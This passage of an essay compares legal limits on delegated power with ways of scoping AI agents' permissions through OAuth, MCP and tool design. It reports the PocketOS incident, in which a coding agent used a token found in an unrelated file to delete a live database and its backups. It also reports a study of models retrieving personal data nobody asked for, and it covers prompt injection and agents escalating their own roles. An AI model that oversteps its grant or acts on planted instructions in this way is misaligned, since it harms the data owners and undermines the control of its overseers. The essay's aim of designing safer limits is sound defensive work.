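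The agent may also be able to edit its standing instructions, which it reads at the start of each task. This makes prompt injection more harmful, because planted text that changes those instructions can affect every later task until someone notices, while text that changes a single email does limited damage.

Many organisations grant permissions through roles, which are named bundles such as "editor" or "administrator". An agent that sets up accounts for new employees needs to assign some of these roles. If it can assign any role to any account, it can make itself an administrator. The same concern arises if an agent can create credentials with more authority than its own.

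These powers are easy to overlook because they can look small. Programs use the Microsoft Graph interface to reach an organisation's Microsoft data, including email, files and user accounts. They send each request to an endpoint, an address that handles one kind of operation. One Graph permission lets a program create permission grants, records that authorise applications to act for users. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, found that this permission covers only 11 endpoints. A broad permission to change the organisation's directory of users and applications also lets a program create these grants, and it covers 355 endpoints.

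The number of endpoints understates the reach of the permission with 11, because it leaves out everything that the new grants would allow. If one of them covers email, the application that receives it can use mail endpoints that are not among the 11. Microsoft rates this permission 4 on a scale from 1 to 4, the same as the other permission, which has about thirty times as many endpoints. Xu uses the pair to show that such a scale can hide a large difference in reach. That criticism is fair, but in this case the top rating is a better warning to a delegator than the number of endpoints.

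A delegator can find the real reach of a permission like this by starting with the acts it allows directly, adding whatever those acts could authorise, and repeating until nothing new appears. Suppose an agent can only read new employees' forms and assign one of three roles, which allow 5, 20 and 400 operations. If it can assign the largest role to itself, those two powers let it perform at least 400 operations. If that role can create further roles, the agent may be able to reach the whole system.

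### Keeping the settings out of reach

The safest design is to store an agent's permissions, instructions and role assignments where the agent can't change them with any of its credentials. The agent can still suggest a change and give its reasons, but someone with a separate account decides whether to make it, much as a government without a Henry VIII clause has to bring a bill to Parliament to change an Act.

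The restriction should also cover other agents' settings, since two agents that can edit each other's permissions have no firm limits. In 1932, Lord Donoughmore's committee similarly thought that delegated powers should not normally include the power to amend any Act, whether the enabling Act or another.

Governments can argue that Parliament is too slow to make every small correction. This argument is much weaker for software, because a person can usually change a setting in minutes. It has some force when an agent works overnight or when one team looks after thousands of agents. But in many of these cases, the delegator can approve a specific change in advance, such as access to a backup folder if the main one fails.

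Agents need consequential amendments as well. If an agent renames a folder, a permission that refers to the old name may stop working. The delegator could let the agent update its permissions, but it is safer to identify the folder by a number that stays the same when the name changes. If that is impossible, the software can check that both names refer to the same folder and then let the agent replace the old name with the new one in the permission. The agent should not decide whether a change is merely consequential.

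### Allowing only changes that narrow the grant

It can be useful for an agent to reduce its own permissions. An agent that has sent the last email in a task could give up its access to the mailbox, and one that finds a suspicious message could suspend its power to make payments until a person has looked at the message.

Software can enforce this by comparing the agent's permissions before and after the change. The new set of permissions, P′, must be a subset of the old set, P (P′ ⊆ P). Xu describes a related system, ChainCaps, which prevents authority from growing as an agent passes data through a chain of tools.

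The software has to compare what the grant permits before and after a change, not how much text it contains. Deleting text can remove a permission, as it did for travellers when the Home Office deleted the transit scheme from the Rules, or add one, as when an agent deletes a line that blocks payments to new suppliers. An agent that removes a duty to keep a log or ask for approval also widens its grant, because it can then act without that check.

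Replacing a large permission with a smaller one can also fail the test. Neither of the two Graph permissions contains the other, so an agent that swapped the one with 355 endpoints for the one with 11 would gain access it did not have. The software should refuse the swap, even though it would reduce the total number of endpoints.

The comparison works for lists of tools, sums of money and dates, but not for instructions in ordinary language. A program can detect that someone has replaced "serious" with "more than minor", but it cannot reliably tell whether the new words lower the threshold. The Home Secretary's lawyers and the judges disagreed on that question. The agent should therefore not be able to change written instructions at all. A US statute does let the Federal Communications Commission add to the "principles" that guide it, a power that the next section discusses.

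Even when an agent has the power only to narrow its grant, someone could trick it into giving up a permission it needs, and the work would stop until a person restored it. For most office tasks this delay is tolerable, and people tend to notice it quickly. That power would be a poor choice for an agent that passes on alarms in a hospital.

### Agents that have to manage permissions

Some agents, such as one that handles IT help desk requests, cannot do their job without changing permissions. The delegator should draft this power as carefully as a Henry VIII clause. The grant should list the roles the agent may assign and the accounts that may receive them. It should exclude the agent's own account and any role that can assign roles or create credentials. It should not let the agent make whatever changes it "thinks necessary", the wording that peers rejected in 2002.

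The delegator should also get notice of every change and keep a complete record, so that nobody has to give the answer the Home Office gave about its concessions. Emergency changes need an end date. Lord Donoughmore's committee wanted every Henry VIII clause to expire a year after its Act passed, but a help desk could reasonably set the limit at a day or a week. If the organisation still needs the change after that, the person responsible for the settings can make it permanent.

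## Stating the purpose and the limits

After choosing the AI agent's powers and preventing it from changing the settings, the delegator still has to state in the grant what the powers are for and where they end. In the United States, the Constitution requires Congress to do this when it delegates. The Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and the nondelegation doctrine forbids Congress to pass that power on. Congress may let officials apply its laws and fill in details, as long as the statute gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow.

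### The intelligible principle

The phrase comes from *J.W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928), a case about the import duty on barium dioxide, which Congress had set at four cents a pound. Congress let the President change the rate by up to half to offset differences in production costs between the United States and competing countries. The President therefore had a purpose, a fact to establish and a range of two to six cents. The Court upheld the statute.

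Later cases turned the phrase into a test, which Justice Kagan restated in the US Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Congress must make clear "the general policy" that an agency has to pursue and "the boundaries" of its power. The courts and the public must also be able to tell whether the agency has followed the law. Congress must give more guidance when it delegates more power. It can say little about how an agency should define "country elevator", a kind of grain store, but has to say more about how an agency should make rules that affect the whole economy.

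Only two grants have ever failed the test, both in 1935 and both from the National Industrial Recovery Act, a Depression-era law meant to revive the economy. In *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*, the Court struck down a power to ban the transport of certain petroleum products, because Congress had not indicated whether, when or why the President should use it. In *A.L.A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States*, it struck down a power to approve "codes of fair competition" for trades and industries across the country. Congress had stated some aims for the codes, such as rehabilitating and expanding the economy, but these were so general that almost any code would have served them. A manager who tells an AI agent to "grow the business" likewise states an aim too general to limit what the agent does.

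The Court has since upheld powers defined in very general terms, such as powers to set air quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health", to set "just and reasonable" rates, and to regulate in the "public interest". The judges read these phrases in context. In a broadcasting statute, for example, they took the meaning of "public interest" from the statute's purpose and other requirements.

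### A fund without a numerical cap

The 2025 case concerned a fund that subsidises phone and internet services for people on low incomes, rural areas, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Under a 1996 statute, telecommunications companies pay for it, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates them, sets the payments every quarter. The FCC divides the fund's expected costs by the companies' expected revenue, and each company pays that percentage of its own expected revenue. If the fund's expected costs are 25% of the companies' expected revenue, a company that expects to earn $100 million pays $25 million. The companies can pass the cost on to their customers.

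Consumers' Research, a non-profit organisation, argued that these payments were taxes and that Congress must set a rate or a cap for any tax that an agency collects. The 1996 statute set neither and only required the FCC to collect a "sufficient" amount. A federal appeals court ruled for Consumers' Research, partly because the FCC relied on a private company to help calculate the payments (discussed later under passing authority on). On 27 June 2025 the Supreme Court reversed that decision, six to three.

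Kagan, writing for the majority, thought that a rule requiring a number would produce absurd results. If Congress let the FCC collect up to $5 trillion, far more than the fund could ever need, the statute would satisfy the rule but leave the FCC free to do almost anything. The rule would also strike down any statute without a number, however tightly its wording confined the agency. She also pointed out that many existing statutes have no number. The Federal Reserve Board, for instance, charges the regional Federal Reserve Banks "an assessment sufficient to pay its estimated expenses".

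Consumers' Research read "sufficient" as only a minimum. Kagan answered that the word sets a maximum too, because an amount far above what a purpose requires is excessive. If you ask a friend to order sufficient food for five people and they order 500 boxes of pizza, they have not followed your instructions.

The example works because you told the friend how many people were coming. "Sufficient" limits nothing if the delegate can also decide what the money is for, so Kagan next considered whether Congress had defined the programme. Congress had named the groups the fund should help and listed what the FCC must consider when choosing which services to subsidise. The list includes whether a service is essential to education, public health or public safety, and whether a substantial majority of residential customers already subscribe to it. The service must also be affordable. Kagan read these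 as separate conditions that a service has to meet. Together with "sufficient", they roughly determined how much the FCC could raise.

An instruction to an AI agent can work in the same way. "Order enough printer paper for the twelve people in this office until the end of March" sets a minimum and a maximum, even though its only numbers are a headcount and a date. "Buy enough advertising" sets neither, because nobody has said what the advertising should achieve.

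### Adding principles to the mandate

The 1996 statute lists six principles for the FCC's policies and lets the FCC add others that are "necessary and appropriate" to protect the public interest. Consumers' Research argued that the FCC could use this power to rewrite its own authority, which would make the power rather like a Henry VIII clause.

Kagan rejected the argument because any new principle must also be "consistent with" the rest of the statute. The FCC cannot use a new principle to change the six principles, the conditions a service must meet or the groups that may benefit. It can only use one to narrow the grant, by restricting its own choices further.

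The FCC has added two principles so far. One requires it to treat competing companies and technologies neutrally, which narrows its choices. The other encourages support for advanced services, including broadband. That could also narrow its choices, if the FCC used it to pick among services that already met the conditions. But an official might also cite it to justify funding a service that most households did not yet have. On Kagan's reading, that funding would be unlawful, and someone could ask a court to stop it.

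An AI agent might be allowed to save notes for later tasks as long as they are consistent with its instructions, but no court reviews whether they are. A note such as "the team prefers quick decisions" might lead the agent to skip a check, so a person should approve these notes like any other change to its instructions.

### The dissent

Justice Gorsuch dissented, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito. He accepted the intelligible principle test for this case but thought the statute failed it. He argued that Congress should have to give more guidance when it delegates the power to tax, because that power is one of the government's greatest. He could find no case in which the Court had let an agency impose a domestic tax unless Congress had set the rate, apart from some old property taxes for which Congress had capped the total. He thought the statutes without numerical limits that Kagan cited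 were different because they concerned fees. A fee pays for a benefit the payer receives or a cost the payer causes, which limits its amount.

Gorsuch also disputed that the statute contained real conditions. Congress had told the FCC to "consider the extent to which" a service is essential or widely used, and an official can consider something and then decide against it. The FCC had read the words that way since 1997, saying that it must consider all the criteria but that a service need not meet each one. In 1996 the FCC was debating whether to subsidise touch-tone phones. It later paid for rural broadband and, more recently, Wi-Fi on school buses. Gorsuch accused the majority of rewriting the statute to save it.

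His reading of the wording is more convincing. "Consider" does not normally mean "require", and Kagan relied partly on a concession by the government's lawyer that a service must meet every criterion. The majority also declined to rule on two provisions that let the FCC fund "additional" and "advanced" services for schools, libraries and health care providers, because Consumers' Research had not challenged them separately. A drafter can avoid this dispute by writing "only if". An AI agent told to consider price, quality and speed when choosing a supplier can justify almost any choice. Telling it to choose a supplier only if it charges less than £500 and can deliver by Friday rules out any supplier that fails either condition.

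The two sides disagreed about whether the fund had grown. Kagan compared 1999 with 2024 and found that the companies' payments had risen only from $7.4 billion to $8.4 billion after adjusting for inflation. Gorsuch started from 1998 and found that spending had nearly doubled. Kagan objected that some of the programmes had barely begun in 1998, and Gorsuch replied that this was the point. It is easier to check whether an agency has exceeded a cap than whether it has collected more than a "sufficient" amount, which may take a lawsuit to settle.

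Gorsuch partly agreed that a cap of $5 trillion would be pointless, but saw some value even in a very high number. Members of Congress would have to explain to voters why they had approved it, and would probably choose a lower one to avoid having to. Similarly, a manager who would happily write "spend what you need" may well hesitate before entering £1,000,000 as a spending limit.

### Whether the doctrine restrains anyone

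Critics of the nondelegation doctrine usually object that courts hardly ever enforce it. The Supreme Court has not used it to strike down a statute since 1935. Justice Kavanaugh, who joined the majority, conceded that the test "has historically not packed much punch". Justice Gorsuch called the Court's responses to Congress giving its power away "feeble".

In *Interring the Nondelegation Doctrine* (2002), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule went further and argued that the Constitution contains no such doctrine. In their view, Congress uses legislative power when it passes a statute letting an agency make rules, and the agency uses executive power when it makes them. Congress would give away legislative power only if it let someone else do things like vote on bills. Justice Scalia took a similar view of ordinary delegations, but he thought a grant could be so broad and free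 of limits that Congress had in effect handed over its own power. He considered this "a question of degree", which helps explain why judges so rarely find that Congress has gone too far.

The critics are right that the doctrine has done little to stop broad statutes. But a court can still hold an agency to whatever limits a statute contains, and Posner and Vermeule did not dispute that. Kavanaugh noted that judges now interpret statutes without deferring to the agency and expect Congress to grant major powers in clear words. As Gorsuch pointed out, these rules cannot help when Congress clearly grants a power with no boundaries.

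No court will strike down a grant to an AI agent because the grant's purpose is too vague, so the delegator has to apply the test before the agent starts work. In practice, the delegator can imagine a clearly wrong act and check whether a stranger who had only the written grant could tell that the act exceeded it.

### Stricter rules in Germany and the EU

Other constitutions spell out what an enabling law must contain. Under Article 80 of the Parliamentary Council's *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* (1949), a law that lets ministers make regulations must specify the content, purpose and scope of the power. Each regulation must also state its legal basis, so a reader can trace it to the law that authorised it. Sixteen years earlier, the Enabling Act of 1933 had let Hitler's government make laws without parliament.

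EU legislation can let the European Commission, the EU's executive, supplement or amend it. When it does, *Article 290* of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016) requires the legislation to explicitly define the "objectives, content, scope and duration" of the power. Germany's Article 80 does not mention duration. Article 290 also bars legislators from delegating the "essential elements of an area".

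Deciding what is essential can be hard. In *Parliament v Council* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice annulled rules on sea border surveillance because they gave border guards powers to stop and search ships and people. Decisions about such powers involve political choices and can interfere with fundamental rights, so the legislature had to make them. The court was applying an older version of the rule, but its reasoning suggests that a technical detail can be essential if it decides how officials may treat people.

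Chamon (2018) explains in *Limits to delegation under Article 290 TFEU* that courts can enforce these requirements by checking the legislation against the Treaty or the Commission's actions against the legislation. A person reviewing an AI agent's mistake should likewise check both whether the agent violated its grant of authority and whether that grant was clear enough to follow.

The four headings in Article 290 are a useful template for a written grant. The table applies them to an AI agent that books train travel for a sales team.

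| Heading | Too vague to check | Clear enough to check |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Help people travel | Get staff to client meetings that are in their calendars |
| Content | Sort out their trips | Search for trains and reserve standard-class seats |
| Scope | Anyone who needs it | The eight members of the sales team, for journeys within Great Britain |
| Duration | Until further notice | Until 31 March |

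The manager would keep the essential decisions, such as who needs to attend a meeting and whether anyone may travel first class, while the agent could choose between the 8:15 and the 8:45.

### Skeleton bills and the delegated powers memorandum

A skeleton bill has much the same fault as the codes provision in *Schechter*, because it grants the power before anyone has settled the policy. British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament for being too vague, so once a skeleton bill has passed, its powers are valid and a judge reviewing the regulations has little to compare them with. In the legal aid case, the judges relied on the Act's purpose and on how it sorted types of case, and a skeleton Act might have given them neither.

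Parliament therefore has to find the fault before it passes the bill. The department responsible for a bill writes a delegated powers memorandum for the Lords committee on delegated powers. In it, the department lists each power, explains why ministers need it and why the bill cannot settle the matter itself, and justifies the proposed level of parliamentary scrutiny. The committee then reports to the House.

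The Railways Bill shows how this works and where it falls short. The bill creates Great British Railways, a public body that will run the tracks and most passenger trains. The Department for Transport's memorandum is dated 5 November 2025, according to Parallel Parliament, a website that tracks bills. The Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee responded in its *4th Report* (2026), published on 10 July 2026.

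The committee's main criticism concerned clause 71, which lets ministers amend existing contracts for access to the tracks. The department wanted the power for the handover from Network Rail, the current owner of the tracks, to the new body. The committee agreed that the department needed some such power, but Rail Technology Magazine's *Lords Committee Warns Railways Bill Powers Are “Wider Than Necessary”* reports that nothing in the clause limited it to the handover. The department promised that ministers would not use the power "lightly" and would preserve the core rights in the contracts as far as possible. The committee replied that it judges powers "on how any Government might use them", not on what the current one intends. Rail Business Daily's *House of Lords Committee ‘flags concerns’ with Railways Bill* adds that the committee thought a narrower clause would have made the assurances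 unnecessary. The committee recommended writing the purpose into the clause and requiring both Houses to approve each use.

The committee also criticised two Henry VIII clauses in the bill. One let ministers make consequential amendments to "this or any other Act", including Acts that Parliament had not yet passed. The other let them change the definition of the infrastructure that the new body controls, which is used throughout the bill. The department argued that technology might change, but the committee found it hard to see why that would require a new definition. It recommended excluding future Acts from the first power and removing the second. The Lords can ignore the committee's recommendations, but these often lead to amendments.

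The department had stated its purpose clearly enough, but in a document that would not bind anyone after the bill became law. Similarly, if a company gives an AI assistant access to everything in its staff's calendars, assuring them that it will read the calendars only to arrange meetings does not narrow that access.

A delegator can still benefit from writing a short memorandum that justifies each permission in one line. If nobody can explain why an agent that books trains needs to delete calendar events, the delegator should remove that permission. The memorandum's reader should be someone other than the person who wants the agent to have the access.

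### Whether an AI agent keeps to its instructions

A purpose written into an AI agent's instructions restrains the agent only if the model follows it. In *OVERACT*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested how often models look up personal data that nobody asked for. They built simulated services in eight areas, including banking, healthcare and travel, each with six tools. They wrote 720 requests and labelled each with the smallest set of tools that would satisfy it. They ran seven models on every request three times under each of six instructions, for 90,720 runs.

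When told only to help the user, the models called an average of 1.72 tools for every tool needed. The averages for individual models ranged from 1.18 to 2.39. In one case, a user asked for an update on their finances. The labelled answer was their current account balance, but the model also retrieved their transactions, savings, cards and account details, which included their address and part of their social security number.

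The wording of the request had the largest effect on how many unnecessary tools the models called. Each request came in precise, moderate and vague versions that needed the same tools. The models called almost no extra tools for precise requests but about 2.7 times as many tools as necessary for vague ones. Randomness in the models' output made no significant difference. Giving the models more tools to choose from increased the extra calls, but only up to about 24 tools.

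Zhang and colleagues also compared five instructions meant to keep the models within the request. The table shows the averages across all seven models.

| Instruction | Tools called per tool needed | Share of needed tools called | Categories of personal data accessed unnecessarily, per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the tools to help the user | 1.72 | 93% | 1.34 |
| First state what the user is asking for | 1.74 | 96% | 1.33 |
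| Do only what the user explicitly requests | 1.42 | 89% | 0.90 |
| Access the minimum data and follow least privilege | 1.18 | 86% | 0.53 |
| Ask a question if the request is ambiguous | 1.09 | 74% | 0.59 |
| Use only the tools on this list | 0.96 | 95% | 0.01 |

Having the models restate the request made almost no difference. Instructing them to follow least privilege cut unnecessary access to personal data by about 60%, but they also missed more of the tools they needed. Asking the user a question would probably work better in practice than it did here, because the simulated users never answered and so the models could not finish the task.

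Only the list of permitted tools nearly eliminated unnecessary access without making the models less useful, even though it was just an instruction and no software blocked the other tools. But the researchers knew in advance which tools each request needed and listed exactly those. When they added spare tools to the list, the models used them roughly in proportion to the number added. A delegator who lists extra tools "just in case" should therefore expect the agent to use some of them.

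Zhang and colleagues suggest a simple explanation. Suppose a model assigns a penalty of *m* to missing a needed tool and *u* to calling an unneeded one. If the probability that the task needs a tool is *p*, calling it makes sense when *pm* is greater than (1 − *p*)*u*, or when *p* is greater than *u*/(*m* + *u*). A model that treats an incomplete answer as four times as bad as an unnecessary look at someone's data will call any tool with more than a 20% chance of being needed. A vague request puts more tools above that threshold. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers offer it as an interpretation, not a finding about what happens inside the models.

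Some models also checked their own plans. When they only listed the planned calls and justified each one, unnecessary access to personal data rose by 9% on moderate and vague requests. When they also removed the calls they could not justify, that access fell by 43% compared with no check. Even with this step, one model interpreted a request for "the latest" on a user's social media as covering their posts, messages and followers, and removed only the analytics. The President's lawyers had similarly read "regulate" broadly. A justification is more useful when someone else reads it and can refuse the request, as with the memorandum.

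The study probably overstates the problem in one respect, because it counted anything beyond the literal words of a request as excess. Many people who ask for an update on their finances would be glad to see their savings. People who judged 340 of the extra calls considered 71% unwanted, 12% wanted and the rest neutral. For vague requests, the unwanted share was still 64%. The study tested only seven models, all from Chinese developers, so models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google might behave differently.

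In another respect the study understates the risk, because nobody was trying to trick the models. Prompt injection can override an instruction to follow least privilege as easily as any other instruction. The tools also mostly read data, so the results do not show how often models would make payments or delete files without being asked.

### Which limits need software

Software should enforce the limits it can check from the tool call itself, such as which tools the agent may use, which folders it may open, whom it may email, how much it may spend and when its access ends. It should do so even if the model nearly always obeys the same limits when they are written in its instructions.

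Other limits depend on judgment. A program cannot reliably check whether a purchase is necessary, whether a reply answers the customer's question or whether a file is relevant to a complaint. These limits have to be stated in words, which should name the purpose, the people who should benefit and the conditions that must be met. Some can be made checkable with a little work. The FCC could compare subscription figures with a test such as "a substantial majority of residential customers", but it could not use figures to decide whether a service is "essential to education".

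A permission works best when it states the purpose in words and the limit in numbers. A manager who asks an AI agent to order enough lunch for five people can also set a £75 limit on the card. The instruction specifies what to buy, and the limit prevents the agent from ordering 500 pizzas if it misunderstands or someone tricks it. The limit should be close to what the task needs, since a £5,000 limit would still allow a very large order. The worked example on invoices shows how to choose the figure.

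Instructions alone are good enough when a mistake would do little harm and be easy to undo, such as a badly worded draft or a meeting booked in the wrong room. Looking up medical records requires more than instructions, because nobody can undo the disclosure. If a limit matters that much and no program can check it, the delegator should either have a person approve each act or withhold the power altogether.

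## Choosing OAuth scopes and tools

Once a delegator knows which limits software should enforce, someone has to put them in a form a service can check. Most web services use OAuth, a standard that lets a program act on a person's account without knowing the password. Its scopes usually have short names such as "files:read". Unlike a legislator, who can draft a power in any words the legislature will pass, a delegator has to pick from the scopes the service's developers have defined.

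### From request to tool call

Many AI agents reach other services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for offering tools to a model. Developers download its software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The rules for permissions are in MCP's *Authorization* (2026), part of the version that took effect on 28 July 2026.

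Suppose an employee asks an AI agent to find last year's supplier contracts in the company's file store. The grant then takes five steps:

1. The host program sends the file store a request without a token. The file store refuses it with error code 401. Its reply normally names the scope the request needs, here "files:read", and shows the host how to find the authorization server, which issues tokens.
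2. The host opens the employee's browser at the authorization server, with a request that names the scope and the file store.
3. The employee sees a consent screen listing the permissions, and accepts or declines.
4. The authorization server sends the browser back to the host with a short code, which the host exchanges for a token. The host also has to present a secret tied to its original request, so nobody who intercepts the code can use it.
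5. The host attaches the token to every later request. The file store checks that the token is valid and unexpired, that the authorization server issued it for this file store, and that it covers the operation. If the token is valid but the scope is too narrow, the file store replies with error code 403.

A person usually looks at the grant only on the consent screen, which shows the scope but not the task. After that, the file store accepts the token from whoever presents it, so a thief's requests would look the same as the agent's.

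Some agents skip these steps. Authorization is optional in MCP, and tools that run on the user's own computer should take their credentials from their environment, such as a key saved in a settings file. Someone may have saved that key for another purpose, long before the agent was in use.

### What a scope leaves out

The scope "files:read" names an action and a kind of data but doesn't limit the agent to supplier contracts, so the agent can also open payroll records if the employee has access to them. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, explains that scopes work well for a request to read someone's profile but cannot express "please let me transfer an amount of 45 Euros to Merchant A". Developers could define a scope for small payments, but they can't create one for every sum and recipient in advance.

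A payment scope therefore resembles a power of attorney over all the delegator's banking. *Rich Authorization Requests*, also known as RFC 9396, is a standard for writing something closer to a special power, which covers one transaction. The host sends a structured description of what it wants to do, in addition to a scope or in place of one. The standard's main example is a bank transfer:

| Part of the request | Content |
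|---|---|
| Type | Payment initiation |
| Actions | Start the payment, check its status, cancel it |
| Amount | €123.50 |
| Recipient | Merchant A, with its account number |
| Reference | The merchant's reference number |

The authorization server uses these details to ask for the customer's consent, and the customer can then choose which account to pay from. The server attaches the approved details to the token or supplies them when the bank's payment service checks the token. If prompt injection later makes the agent try to send the money to a different account, the payment service can refuse because the token names Merchant A. The protection is weaker if the planted text reaches the agent before the host writes the request. The wrong account number would then appear on the consent screen, and the customer would have to notice it.

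A detailed request can still be too broad if it is written carelessly. If a host asks in a single entry to "read" and "write" a customer's "contacts" and "photos", the request covers every combination under the standard, so the agent may change the contacts as well as the photos. A host that only needs to read the contacts and change the photos has to send two entries.

The standard also has no general method for deciding whether one request is narrower than another. "Write" may include "read" in one service but not in another. A delegator who wants to let an agent narrow its own grant therefore needs rules for comparing requests of each type.

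A bank can check that €123.50 is going to Merchant A, but it still can't check the payment's purpose, such as whether the company ordered anything from Merchant A.

Support is the other difficulty. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (2026) points out that each service has to define its own types of request and that hosts have no standard way to learn how to fill them in. This January draft from the IETF, which develops internet standards, proposed that services publish machine-readable descriptions, but it was still a draft in August. RFC 9396 is also not on the list of standards on which MCP bases its authorization rules. A delegator should check that a service supports detailed requests before relying on them.

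### Putting the missing limits in the tool

Where the available scopes are too broad, the host can give the model a narrower tool. For example, an agent may need to email a weekly report to one client, while the mail service may only offer a scope for sending email to anyone. The host can hold a token with that scope but give the model a single tool, "send weekly report", with the client's address fixed in its code. The model writes the text but cannot change the recipient. Similarly, a payment tool can reject any sum above £200, and a file tool can refuse to open anything outside a single folder.

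Such a tool limits the agent only if the agent can't get the token and contact the service directly. An agent that can run commands on the computer where the host stores its tokens may be able to do this. The delegator should therefore choose the narrowest suitable scope, even if the tool permits less than that scope, and keep tokens where the agent can't read them.

### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 an AI agent used a token that allowed far more than its owner thought. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it was working for PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* dates the incident to 24 April and reports that the agent was working on a task in the company's staging environment, a copy of its systems for testing. Computing's *AI coding agent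 goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the agent deleted the live database and its backups with one request to Railway, the company's cloud provider. The outage lasted 30 hours.

The agent had found the token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created it to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses that point to its services. But the token also worked for every other operation in Railway's programming interface, including deleting the volumes that store customers' data. According to The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, the founder of PocketOS wrote "We had no idea" and complained that Railway gave no warning when PocketOS created the token. *Empty Pockets* also criticised PocketOS for keeping the token with its code.

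Railway confirmed the main facts. Abdelwahab wrote on the company's blog that customers who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, while the same request through the programming interface took effect at once. Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface. The delay makes a deletion easier to reverse but does not by itself reduce what a token allows.

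PocketOS had a clear and narrow purpose for the token, but nothing in the token limited it to that purpose. Nor had anyone meant to give the token to the agent. In practice, the agent could use every credential in the files it could open, so a delegator who works out an agent's reach has to search those files too. A delegator can also test a token with a harmless request that ought to fail. PocketOS could have used its domain token to request a list of its databases, and a successful reply would have shown that the token allowed more than domain changes.

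### Starting small and asking for more

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* covers a similar danger, in which an attacker steals a token that carries every scope a service offers. It recommends starting with a few low-risk scopes, such as those for reading, and requesting others when the agent first needs them. If the agent that was looking for contracts tries to correct one, the file store returns error 403 and names the required scope, "files:write". The host then takes the employee back to the consent screen. The employee can judge this request better than one made during set-up, because there is now a particular contract to correct. The service can also log when the agent gained each permission.

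The current rules weaken this advice when the file store's first refusal names no scope. The host should then request every scope on the service's published list. That list is supposed to contain only the minimum for basic use, but the same guidance identifies publishing every possible scope as a common mistake. The justification, which also appears in the previous version, Model Context Protocol (2025), is that a general-purpose host lacks the information about each service needed to choose scopes, so the user can decide on the consent screen. But many users lack that information too.

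Grants also tend to grow. When a host asks for a new scope, it should ask again for the earlier ones as well. Otherwise, an agent can get stuck in a loop. WunderGraph's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes how engineers at the software company found this problem. Their server named only the scope that each operation needed, and the host replaced its old scopes with the new one. An agent then gains permission to write but loses permission to read, and when it asks for read permission again, it loses permission to write. The 2025 rules let each service decide whether to repeat the earlier scopes, but the 2026 version makes the host responsible for keeping them.

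Each new request combines the scopes the host has already requested with those the service now requires, so the set of requested scopes never shrinks. An agent that needed edit access to correct one contract on Monday can still edit files on Friday unless someone narrows or ends the grant. The *Security Best Practices* even let a service add scopes that the host is likely to need soon. Zhang and colleagues' results on spare tools suggest this is unwise.

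### When no grant is the smallest

The advice to start with the minimum permissions works only if a minimum exists. Xu tested whether one does, using Google's and Microsoft's published tables of the operations that each scope or permission allows.

Let *M*(*s*) be the set of operations that scope *s* allows. If a grant *F* consists of several scopes, its reach *A*(*F*) is everything that at least one of them allows:

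*A*(*F*) = ⋃ *M*(*s*), for all *s* in *F*

A task *T* is also a set of operations, and a grant *F* is sufficient if *T* ⊆ *A*(*F*). A sufficient grant *F* is minimal if no other sufficient grant has a reach that is a proper subset of *A*(*F*).

A task can have several minimal grants. Suppose an agent has to read one calendar entry. One scope lets it read calendars and contacts, and another lets it read and edit calendars. Either is sufficient, but each allows something the other doesn't, so neither is smaller.

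Xu generated tasks by grouping related operations in the tables, such as everything a program can do with one kind of Google resource, then computed every minimal grant for each task.

| Tasks | Number | Share with no single smallest grant |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Graph, acting for a user with a work account | 493 | 29.8% |
| Microsoft Graph, acting as an application in its own right | 450 | 30.7% |
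| Microsoft Graph, acting for a user with a personal account | 24 | 33.3% |
| Google, all operations on one resource | 2,822 | 3.2% |
| Google, random sets of two, three or five operations | 25,020 | 3.4–4.0% |

Google's lower share fits with its narrower scopes, most of which belong to a single service. The figure for personal Microsoft accounts is based on too few tasks to mean much.

The competing grants can differ widely in how many operations they allow. To edit a message in a Microsoft Teams channel, a program can use a minimal grant that allows 6 operations or another that allows 265. For managing projects in Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, one minimal grant allows 248 operations and another allows 12,247. These are extreme cases. In the typical Google case, the widest minimal grant allowed twice as many operations as the narrowest, and in the typical case for Microsoft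 work accounts, 3.6 times as many. But the gap was more than tenfold in about a sixth of the Google cases and just over a quarter of those for work accounts.

The companies could remove these dilemmas by offering a new permission for only the overlap between the two competing grants. Both grants cover the task, so the overlap does too, and the new permission would be smaller than either. This is realistic where one permission is broad within a single area and the other is narrow but spans several, as in many of the cases. A company has less reason to offer such a permission where the overlap joins services it keeps separate.

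### The BigQuery example

BigQuery is Google's service for storing and analysing large datasets. An agent that must read the basic description of a BigQuery project can use either of two minimal grants.

| | "bigquery" | "cloud-platform.read-only" |
|---|---|---|
| Operations allowed | 286 | 565 |
| Services reached | 10 | 27 |
| Operations that change something | 144 | 61 |

The first grant is narrower but lets the agent change data in BigQuery. The second, Google's read-only credential, covers almost three times as many services. Xu counts 61 operations in the read-only grant that change something. The count relies on each operation's name and type of web request, so some of the 61 may be harmless, but a delegator should still check what a "read-only" grant allows.

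A company that worries most about an agent corrupting its sales figures should prefer the read-only grant. One that keeps confidential files in its other Google services may prefer "bigquery", because an agent with that scope can't open those files and so can't leak them. Both choices satisfy least privilege, so a company can't use that principle to decide between them.

Xu compared pairs of competing grants by the number of operations they allow, how many of those operations change something, the number of services they cover, and whether they reach any administrative functions. In 28.7% of the Google pairs, one grant was narrower by one measure and broader by another. The figures for the two main kinds of Microsoft access were 15.7% and 23.4%.

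Microsoft's own four-point scale seldom distinguishes between the two grants in these pairs, with about 70% of the pairs rated equal. But about 61% of pairs in which one grant plainly contains the other are also rated equal, so the problem is largely that four levels are too few.

### How six models chose

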